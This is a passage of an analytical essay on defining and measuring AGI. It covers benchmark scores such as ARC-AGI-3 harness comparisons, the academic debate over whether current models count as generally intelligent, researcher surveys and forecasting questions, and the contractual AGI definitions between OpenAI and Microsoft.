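The zero for memory also depends on what counts as the system. A model can partly make up for not learning by rereading a long conversation or searching saved documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness without removing it. They think long conversations become too expensive and unwieldy for work that takes days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to test whole systems, might give some credit to a product that takes notes and consults them later. But a person who could remember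 yesterday only by reading a diary would have a serious impairment, so a zero isn't an unreasonable mark for the model itself.

Most well-educated adults probably would not score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues write that this score represents someone who has mastered every ability tested, not someone with a college degree. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and a blind adult would lose the points for visual processing and some of those for working memory, but nobody would conclude that either lacks general intelligence. The informal definition, matching a well-educated adult, is therefore easier to meet than the scoring rule meant to make it precise.

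GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may score higher. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Scores from different times may not be directly comparable, because *A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions and lets graders use the best tests available at the time. Two graders could therefore give the same model different totals. This flexibility protects the definition from models that have memorised a published test, but makes it less operational in Bridgman's sense, since the measurement depends partly on the grader's judgement.

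### One set of games and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning. Players get unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and have to explore, work out the goal and how the game works, and then plan a solution. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn "as efficiently as a human can".

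ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives two sets of scores for OpenAI's newest model on the same games, each from a different harness. In the Standard harness, the model's hidden reasoning is not kept from one request to the next, so the model has to decide what to write down in notes that it can carry through the game. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and also uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue to use its earlier work.

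| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

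On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8%, which is a large improvement. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this.

The headline "a harness, not the model" overstates the harness's role, though. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the effect of keeping the reasoning and using compaction with Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, Sol solved all six levels. But tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%, so if the improvement was similar on the games behind that score, these two features alone don't explain 99.9%, and Astra must also have been better.

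Other harnesses may have an even larger effect. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%, reached 99.95% with Strands Agents' software. This is the vendor's claim about its own product, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's scores.

Which harness is fairer depends on what the test is for. The Standard harness treats every company's model the same way, which makes it better for ranking models. But it is less like the conditions for people, who can remember their train of thought between moves without writing it down. The adapter is closer to normal use of the model, but it relies on features that OpenAI designed for its own product. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

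Astra also played in a third setup, where it could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

"As efficiently as a human can" can also mean several things. ARC Prize measured efficiency by the number of actions taken in a game. It tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline leaves out people who didn't finish, so it is probably harder to beat than the typical person's performance.

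The result looks different if efficiency is measured in money. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332, enough to pay for more than 1,300 human attempts. People are almost certainly further ahead on energy use, since ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain activity costs less than a tenth of a cent per game.

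ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. This fits its definition, because learning a few dozen puzzle games efficiently doesn't show that a system can learn any human skill.

ARC Prize also writes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, which makes success there necessary for AGI but not sufficient. By this standard, Astra's 62.7% means that it isn't AGI yet, while its 99.9% in the adapter doesn't settle whether it is.

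### The dispute in *Nature*

The argument that AGI already exists doesn't depend on Astra. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) made it in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, seven months before Astra's release. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They assume that people have general intelligence and argue that leading language models have it too.

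According to Johnson's account of the article for the University of California, Chen and colleagues don't require a generally intelligent system to be perfect, master every task, think as people do or surpass them. They also argue that it doesn't need a body, goals of its own or the ability to learn from as few examples as a child.

Chen and colleagues divide the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. The first, which includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, is roughly what Turing had in mind. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any people achieve. They hold that current models meet the first two levels, and add that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, without looking inside their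 heads.

Some of the exclusions are clearly right. Nobody is perfect or can do everything, so a definition that required either would be unreachable. The last three are more debatable because most people do have a body and their own goals, and learn quickly. Leaving out these requirements makes the definition easier to meet, particularly for language models.

Chen and colleagues defend each of these exclusions with an example. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his disability didn't make him less intelligent. The Oracle of Delphi would have been intelligent if it had answered accurately whenever someone asked, even without setting its own goals. And a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

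The chess example shows that slow learning doesn't make an existing skill worse. But picking up a new game is itself a cognitive task that people do, and the master who learned chess more slowly may be worse at it. ARC Prize defines AGI by efficient learning. A model that had learned every current human skill from enormous amounts of data, but needed the same amount again for each new skill, could meet Chen and colleagues' definition and fail ARC Prize's.

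Philosophers raised further objections in Daily Nous' discussion of the article, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. They could reply that tasks that need a body are among the few that the word "almost" allows a system to fail, or that such tasks aren't cognitive. Either reply involves another decision about which tasks count.

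Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them. If so, he wrote, language models lack it now and are incapable of it in principle. This claim has the same form as the other impossibility claims, with forming goals as the requirement. The claim that language models are incapable in principle needs its own argument. Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't act unprompted, but that doesn't rule out a future system built around a language model that could.

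Tim Maudlin objected to relying on behaviour at all. A table with a reply to every possible conversation could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin grants this but answers that the example only has to show that behaviour and intelligence are different. He is right, so passing a test can't be what intelligence means, but it can still be good evidence of intelligence in machines far too small to contain the table. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

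He argues more convincingly that when we judge people by what they say, our knowledge that they are people is relevant evidence and not a bias. If a stranger solves hard calculus problems, we can safely assume that they will remember the conversation tomorrow, because these abilities go together in people. GPT-5's marks show that the same answers from it don't support that assumption. Evidence that is enough to judge a person can therefore be too little to judge a machine, so the machine's remaining abilities need separate tests.

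Even after those tests, people who agree about what a model can't do can disagree about whether general intelligence requires it. In the same discussion, David Duffy compared language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't recall previous conversations, and argued that such deficits don't mean someone lacks general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also use the word amnesia, but under their definition a system with this gap isn't AGI.

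Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and then a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, not success on a fixed set of tests. They argue that companies train models on benchmarks or similar material, so high scores may not carry over to situations that differ only slightly.

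This last worry is reasonable, and people can test it by changing the questions. The historical charge is less convincing, because the term has had more than one meaning from the start. Gubrud took the human brain as his standard in 1997, while Goertzel's book left humans out of the definition. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the narrower complaint that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" partway through. Anyone who thinks the two differ could accept their conclusion about one and reject it for the other.

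Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason abstractly. In a study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources, the two often reached the same ratings using different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

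The news study is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong thing to measure. A system that is confident where people would hesitate behaves differently from them, and a test that included unclear cases would detect this. The argument about mechanisms is also hard to reconcile with the argument about history. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, but Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on how much reward an agent collects, not on how it collects it. If that is the right standard, an unfamiliar mechanism doesn't count against a system that performs well.

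The economic evidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite is weaker. They cite analyses from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small share of the tasks in typical jobs, but these are too old to be informative about models from 2026. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but productivity depends on how companies use a system as well as on what it can do. They also criticise others for defining AGI in economic terms, so they can't treat low returns as decisive.

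Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. His two positions are consistent, since GPT-5's 57% is well short of the 100% that this definition requires. Chen and colleagues don't dispute that models have gaps. They set no exact threshold and write that any would be arbitrary. Without one, their claim is hard to refute, because no particular failure would show that a model can't do "almost all" cognitive tasks.

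### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He thought people might look back on this period as when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both have a commercial interest in whether AGI has arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

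The AGI Society, which is linked to the field's main research conference, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's results with many proposed AGI tests. It found that none is generally accepted. The proposals include Turing's game, school-like tests for robots, making a cup of coffee, and doing the jobs that people do. More recent ones include ARC-AGI and ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage chose, which Marcus cited in his response to Huang.

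Astra had no direct result on several of these. For Turing's game, the comparison lists "Prior GPT evidence", which refers to earlier models and may not apply to Astra. In Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, and GPT-4.5 did well only when it played a teenager. A newer model is probably better at imitation when given a character to play, but nobody can infer its score from an earlier model's.

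The AGI Society raises a related problem about mathematics. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, while Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. If the proof is correct, it is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not that Astra is AGI. A company's models may together do everything on a list even if no single model can.

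The results OpenAI did publish for Astra vary widely. It reports 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. These percentages can't be compared directly with each other or with a general pass mark, because a score of 57.9% could be far above or far below what a skilled person would achieve, depending on how hard the tasks are.

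Huang and Brockman may be right under some definition. There is a good case that Astra meets the definition of Chen and colleagues, who already credited weaker models with general intelligence. On the published evidence, it doesn't meet ARC Prize's definition, and its results don't show whether it would get full marks on all ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. Nobody can check what Huang and Brockman said without knowing which definition they have in mind.

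### What scores can settle

Test scores are most useful for refuting claims that machines can't do something specific. GPT-4.5's results showed that interrogators can't always identify language models in three-party Turing tests, at least in five-minute games with amateur judges. Someone might have predicted otherwise from earlier three-party tests, in which interrogators identified older models more than 90% of the time. ARC Prize also reports that Astra's results disproved its expectation that even machines able to solve its games would need many more actions than people.

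Low scores are much weaker evidence that AI systems will never meet a definition. GPT-4 got no points for on-the-spot reasoning, but GPT-5 got seven out of ten. On the Standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between one model and the next. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, but two models from one company can't show that the cause is permanent. Besides the failures, an impossibility claim would need a reason why every system of that kind must keep failing.

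*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better benchmark results are not evidence that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't assess all of those requirements. That is a good reason not to infer AGI from any one test. But the argument goes too far if it means that the scores are no evidence at all, since a high score on a fair test of one requirement is evidence that the system meets that requirement.

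Test scores can't determine which definition of AGI to use. If a system is perfect at mathematics but has no lasting memory, testing it on another thousand mathematics problems won't settle whether it should be called AGI. But testers can learn something about a definition by testing systems whose status is not in dispute. The definition is trivially met if a pocket calculator or ELIZA passes, and too strict if well-educated adults fail a test that uses them as its standard.

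Jones and Bergen used ELIZA as such a check. Their interrogators judged it to be human 23% of the time, so they could usually recognise a simple program. ARC Prize tested its games on people before testing machines on them. The published scores for *A Definition of AGI* cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Giving the same tests to a few dozen adults would show whether 100% is a typical score for an educated person or one that almost nobody reaches.

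## Surveys, forecasting questions and contracts that define AGI

Forecasters need a definition of AGI to know what they are predicting, and companies need one if a contract depends on AGI. Even before anyone tests a machine against the definition, a small change in its wording can move a forecast by decades or determine who gets paid.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its October 2023 survey got answers from 2,778 people who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports that the survey asked in two ways about the automation of all human work.

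Some respondents predicted the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others predicted the arrival of "full automation of labor", defined as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded anything where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and concerned feasibility rather than adoption.

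AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random and analysed 1,714 answers to the tasks question and 774 to the occupations question. With groups this large, it's unlikely that one contained far more optimists by chance.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. These years are often called median dates, though they come from the averaged curve, not from the middle answer in a list of years.

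The gap appeared in every round of the survey:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra existed. About 10% of the researchers it invited responded, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its invitation list.

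Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising. An occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could apparently do every occupation, or come close. By the rule about stricter definitions, "every task" should then come no earlier than "every occupation", but the surveyed researchers put it decades earlier.

### Why the answers differ

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they point out other differences between the questions. For example, only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This should make its dates earlier, since a war or an economic collapse could delay automation.

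The assumption of no disruption probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers. Respondents gave machines an average chance of 54.6% of doing every task within 40 years, assuming no disruption, but only 24.7% of doing every occupation within 50 years. If they had thought a major disruption was 20% likely, and had otherwise treated the questions as equivalent, their answer for occupations should have been at least 44%. They would have to think a disruption was about 55% likely to arrive at 24.7%.

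The other difference is that people in the occupations group first had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. "Every task", by contrast, may bring to mind short, self-contained activities. Elsewhere in the same survey, the tasks included folding laundry and writing a song in the style of a particular artist.

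Respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, makes this mistake. Its summary describes full automation of labor as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question asks only about feasibility. Language models wrote most of the first draft and researchers checked it, so the mistake is apparently a natural one for both to make, and a busy respondent could easily have made it too.

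A less charitable explanation is that respondents didn't think the questions through. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether they really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for generations. The answers don't quite imply this, because no respondent gave both dates. But anyone defending both averages would have to explain what happens in the decades between them.

AI Impacts could distinguish between some of these explanations by changing one feature of the survey at a time. For example, it could include the assumption about disruption in both questions, or ask about all occupations without first asking about particular ones.

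### What the average hides

The middle answers show how different the two groups' expectations were. Half of the respondents in each group gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years:

| What respondents estimated | Median answer for every task | Median answer for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
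| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The table shows another wording effect. People who gave years put a 50% chance on machines doing every task within 20 years, but people who gave probabilities put the chance at only 30%. After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues found that the date was 34 years away for people who gave probabilities and 17 years away for people who gave years. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts keeps asking in several ways because earlier rounds showed that such choices affect the answers.

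For occupations, the average is also partly a compromise between two opposed groups. Adamczewski found that many respondents thought full automation by 2100 almost certain, while many others thought it almost impossible. Few people in either group would defend the resulting 50% date near 2116.

Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question and combines the answers. He gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A single forecast keeps readers from picking whichever date they prefer, which seems to happen in practice. Among 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, he found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts, of which six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

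Combining the two groups' answers doesn't remove the inconsistency, though. If one group misunderstood its question, the average includes that mistake. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the answers is an improvement, and he notes that someone could describe expert opinion here as "undefined or unstable".

The survey is therefore good evidence of how researchers interpret "task" and "occupation", but much weaker evidence of when machines will be able to perform them. It can't establish whether full automation is possible. A respondent who gives it a 0% chance within 50 years may think it can never happen, or only that it will take 60 years.

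A poll by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 did offer "never" as an answer. The poll asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Four people (3.9%) said nobody could build one, while 22.3% said one already existed. This definition requires much less than doing every task, so the answers don't contradict the later dates in AI Impacts' survey. They suggest that few researchers hold the impossibility claim under this wording, but 103 people are too few for a precise estimate, and a count of opinions doesn't show whether the claim is true.

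### A forecast of what experts will agree on

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its respondents include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy research, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round.

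Its definition of AGI requires a system to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This leaves out plumbing and most surgery, so it is narrower than AI Impacts' "every task". But it sets a high standard within each occupation, whereas AI Impacts' "human workers" could mean average ones.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

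Because these dates are conditional, they are earlier than ordinary medians would be. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it comes by then, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Their overall probability for 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% only at a later date, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. Reporting that this person expects AGI by 2050 leaves out the 20% chance they give to it not arriving before 2100.

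The remaining 20% includes cases where AGI arrives after 2100 and cases where machines can do the work but most panelists don't agree that they meet the definition, so it isn't the probability that AGI is impossible. The forecast depends partly on how the panel will judge the machines.

People reporting the results can easily confuse a predicted share of panelists with a probability. In an earlier round, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's report presented this as an ordinary probability and was corrected after criticism, according to an update quoted on the forum page for the institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The two can be very different. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", they would see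 no chance of it winning a majority.

### Metaculus's two lists of tests

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, defines general AI by a list of specific tests rather than a general description. It has one question about the first "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". Both require a single unified system, so a developer can't qualify by bundling separate programs that each pass one test.

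| Question | What the system must do | Problem with the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The contest last ran in 2019 |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on WinoGrande, or a similar test of working out what a word in a sentence refers to | Models may have trained on the published questions |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Outsiders can rarely check the training data |
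| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play | Still testable, but guides to the game are online |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, where judges try hard to expose the machine | Still testable, but expensive |
| General | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions | Still testable, with suitable robot hands |
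| General | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Some of the official answers are wrong |
| General | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS collection on the first attempt | The problems have been public since 2021 |

On 26 July 2026, the median forecasts in Metaculus's list of AGI questions were 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. According to RAND's report, the forecasts for both had earlier shortened from about 50 years to about five.

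These criteria are much easier to check than "every task", but some have become outdated, most clearly the SAT requirement. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the maths section, well above the required score of about 600. But developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, which probably contain more than ten SAT exams. A model could therefore easily score high enough and still not qualify because of its training data, or it could qualify without anyone being able to prove it.

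MMLU has the opposite problem, since a system with perfect knowledge might still fail it. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of its questions in 2024 and found errors in 57% of those on virology. Some of these errors are wrong answers in the answer key, so a system could lose marks for answering correctly, while one that had memorised the key would not. A requirement of 75% in every subject could therefore exclude a system because of mistakes in the test.

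The Loebner requirement can still be met without the contest, because a test of the same type is enough. Someone must decide whether another test is similar enough. For example, GPT-4.5 did well in Jones and Bergen's short games only when it played a character, and it is unclear from the question's wording alone whether that should count.

The criteria for "weakly general" AI aren't strictly weaker than those for general AI. A system could meet the general criteria by passing the long Turing test, building the car and answering the exam and programming questions, yet fail the weakly general criteria because it never played Montezuma's Revenge. Most forecasters presumably think such a system could learn the game, which would explain why they expect weakly general AI first.

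A late date on Metaculus can therefore reflect doubts about robotics, about whether anyone will run an old test, or about how the site will judge an unclear case, rather than doubts about whether machines can be generally intelligent. Comparing Metaculus's dates directly with the others also doesn't show the effect of wording, because its volunteers, the LEAP panel and AI Impacts' respondents are different groups who answered at different times. AI Impacts' own comparison is better evidence of that effect because it assigned its two questions at random within the same survey.

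### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Aguilera Briones distinguishes definitions meant to measure something from those that give someone a contractual right. The best-known contractual definition was in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which began investing in OpenAI in 2019.

OpenAI said publicly that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, defined in its charter as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology, so Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's most valuable future models if the board declared AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute the declaration.

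In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial threshold for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum total profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This condition is very different from outperforming people, because profit depends on prices, competition, running costs and taxes as well as on what a system can do. If a system did every office job perfectly but five rivals sold equally good systems at cost, it might earn almost nothing and so fail the condition. If the rivals then went bankrupt, the same system could meet it without any change to its abilities.

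Narrow systems can also make a lot of money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. Machine learning helps it decide which advertisements to show, and nobody calls those programs generally intelligent. A specialised product with enough customers could therefore meet a profit threshold, although reaching $100 billion is difficult for a business.

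Arguments about what machines can never do mostly don't apply to this definition. Even if someone proved that no language model could understand language or reason about causes, OpenAI's models might still earn $100 billion in profit, because customers pay for useful results. That profit wouldn't refute the proof. Accountants can measure profits, which gives the threshold an advantage over the charter's wording. But the reported condition concerned profits that systems *could* generate, so the companies might still have had to argue about a forecast.

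In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

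The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome. But the announcement included no test or passing score, so two panels could have reached different verdicts on the same system. The new terms also only partly settled who should set such a standard. Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 that "we're there" was a personal opinion, not a declaration under the contract.

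By then, much less depended on a declaration of AGI, because the companies had announced another amendment in April 2026. Under it, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total limit, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Previously, the end of the payments depended on a condition that experts would have had to interpret. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

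## Choosing a definition that is neither trivially met nor unreachable

OpenAI and Microsoft dealt with the vagueness of "AGI" by making less of their contract depend on it. Anyone who still relies on the term needs a definition, and two checks catch many of the bad ones. The human check is whether the people a definition uses as its standard would meet it themselves. If they wouldn't, the definition requires more than human-level ability. The narrow check is whether a plainly narrow system would meet the definition. If one would, the definition isn't about general intelligence.

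Some proposals would be both too hard and too easy to meet. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, including Mustafa Suleyman's test for "artificial capable intelligence", in which an AI system gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Hardly anyone could do this, but a program that only trades shares might, with some luck.

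### Three definitions under the two checks

"Any task a human can do" passes the narrow check, but it fails the human one if it covers the abilities of the whole species, as in Smith-Ruiu's argument. If it covers only one person's abilities, the standard depends on which person is chosen. *The Relativity of AGI* points out that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "human" to be a fixed standard. An AI that matched a typical person might also disappoint people who expect AGI to be general. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes a hypothetical company whose creators explain that their new AI can't multiply 317 by 913 because it is human-level, and most people can't do that either.

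No single person would meet OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" definition, because no one can do most jobs, let alone outperform the people who already do them. OpenAI may well want a standard above human level, but a machine that falls short of it could still be as intelligent as any person.

This definition also has trouble with the narrow check. Julian Togelius (2025), an AI researcher, argues that, taken literally, it means we have already reached AGI several times. In 1800, for example, most people worked on the land, and machines now do most of that work. As people moved to other jobs, "most economically valuable work" came to mean something else. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" excludes a tractor with a driver, but not an automated factory. Aguilera Briones mentions a version from forecasting work that keeps the set of jobs fixed by requiring AI to be able to do over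 90% of those that existed in 2025. Requiring a single system to do them all would also exclude a collection of narrow machines.

A definition of AGI as a system that "learns new skills as efficiently as people" has to specify a wide range of skills. Typical people meet the definition without that requirement, but so could a plainly narrow system such as a phone, which can learn to recognise a new face from one short scan, about as quickly as a person can.

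The narrow check should also cover systems that someone could build. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Most adults would pass, and a chess program wouldn't, but engineers might one day build a robot that makes coffee in any kitchen and does nothing else.

### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Both checks test whether a definition still resembles what people mean by general intelligence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap said that a concept replacing a vague everyday one should be similar to it, exact, fruitful and simple. In one of his examples, zoologists' concept of fish excludes whales, which people used to call fish, but it is more fruitful because the animals it covers have more in common.

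The $100 billion profit threshold is exact and simple but has little to do with intelligence, while "any task a human can do" is familiar but vague. A technical definition can also be exact without measuring the ability it is meant to measure. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) defines a stage between narrow AI and AGI by the number of settings that people have to tune. A system should need none and still perform competitively on varied tasks. Anyone can count settings, and Kriuk accepts that no current system gets to zero. But a developer could lower the count by fixing some settings permanently, which wouldn't make the system more adaptable.

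A fruitful definition of AGI would let us predict that a system meeting it could also cope with tasks that weren't in the test. Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a definition does this, so people have to try it on real systems.

### Levels instead of a single line

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the definitions they reviewed. In their view, a definition of AGI should:

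1. Count what a system can do, not how it does it.
2. Require both generality and good performance.
3. Cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not require physical ones.
4. Count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it.
5. Use tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score.
6. Describe stages on the way to AGI, not just an end point.

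They then proposed levels of performance, each with a narrow and a general version. Level 0 is for things that aren't AI, such as calculator software. The examples date from 2023:

| Level | Bar | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
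| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Some people who seem to disagree about AGI are using the term for different levels. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that leading language models were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place the definition behind that claim at "Emerging", Legg's at "Competent" and the one in OpenAI's charter closer to "Exceptional". The same system could therefore meet Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition and fall far short of OpenAI's.

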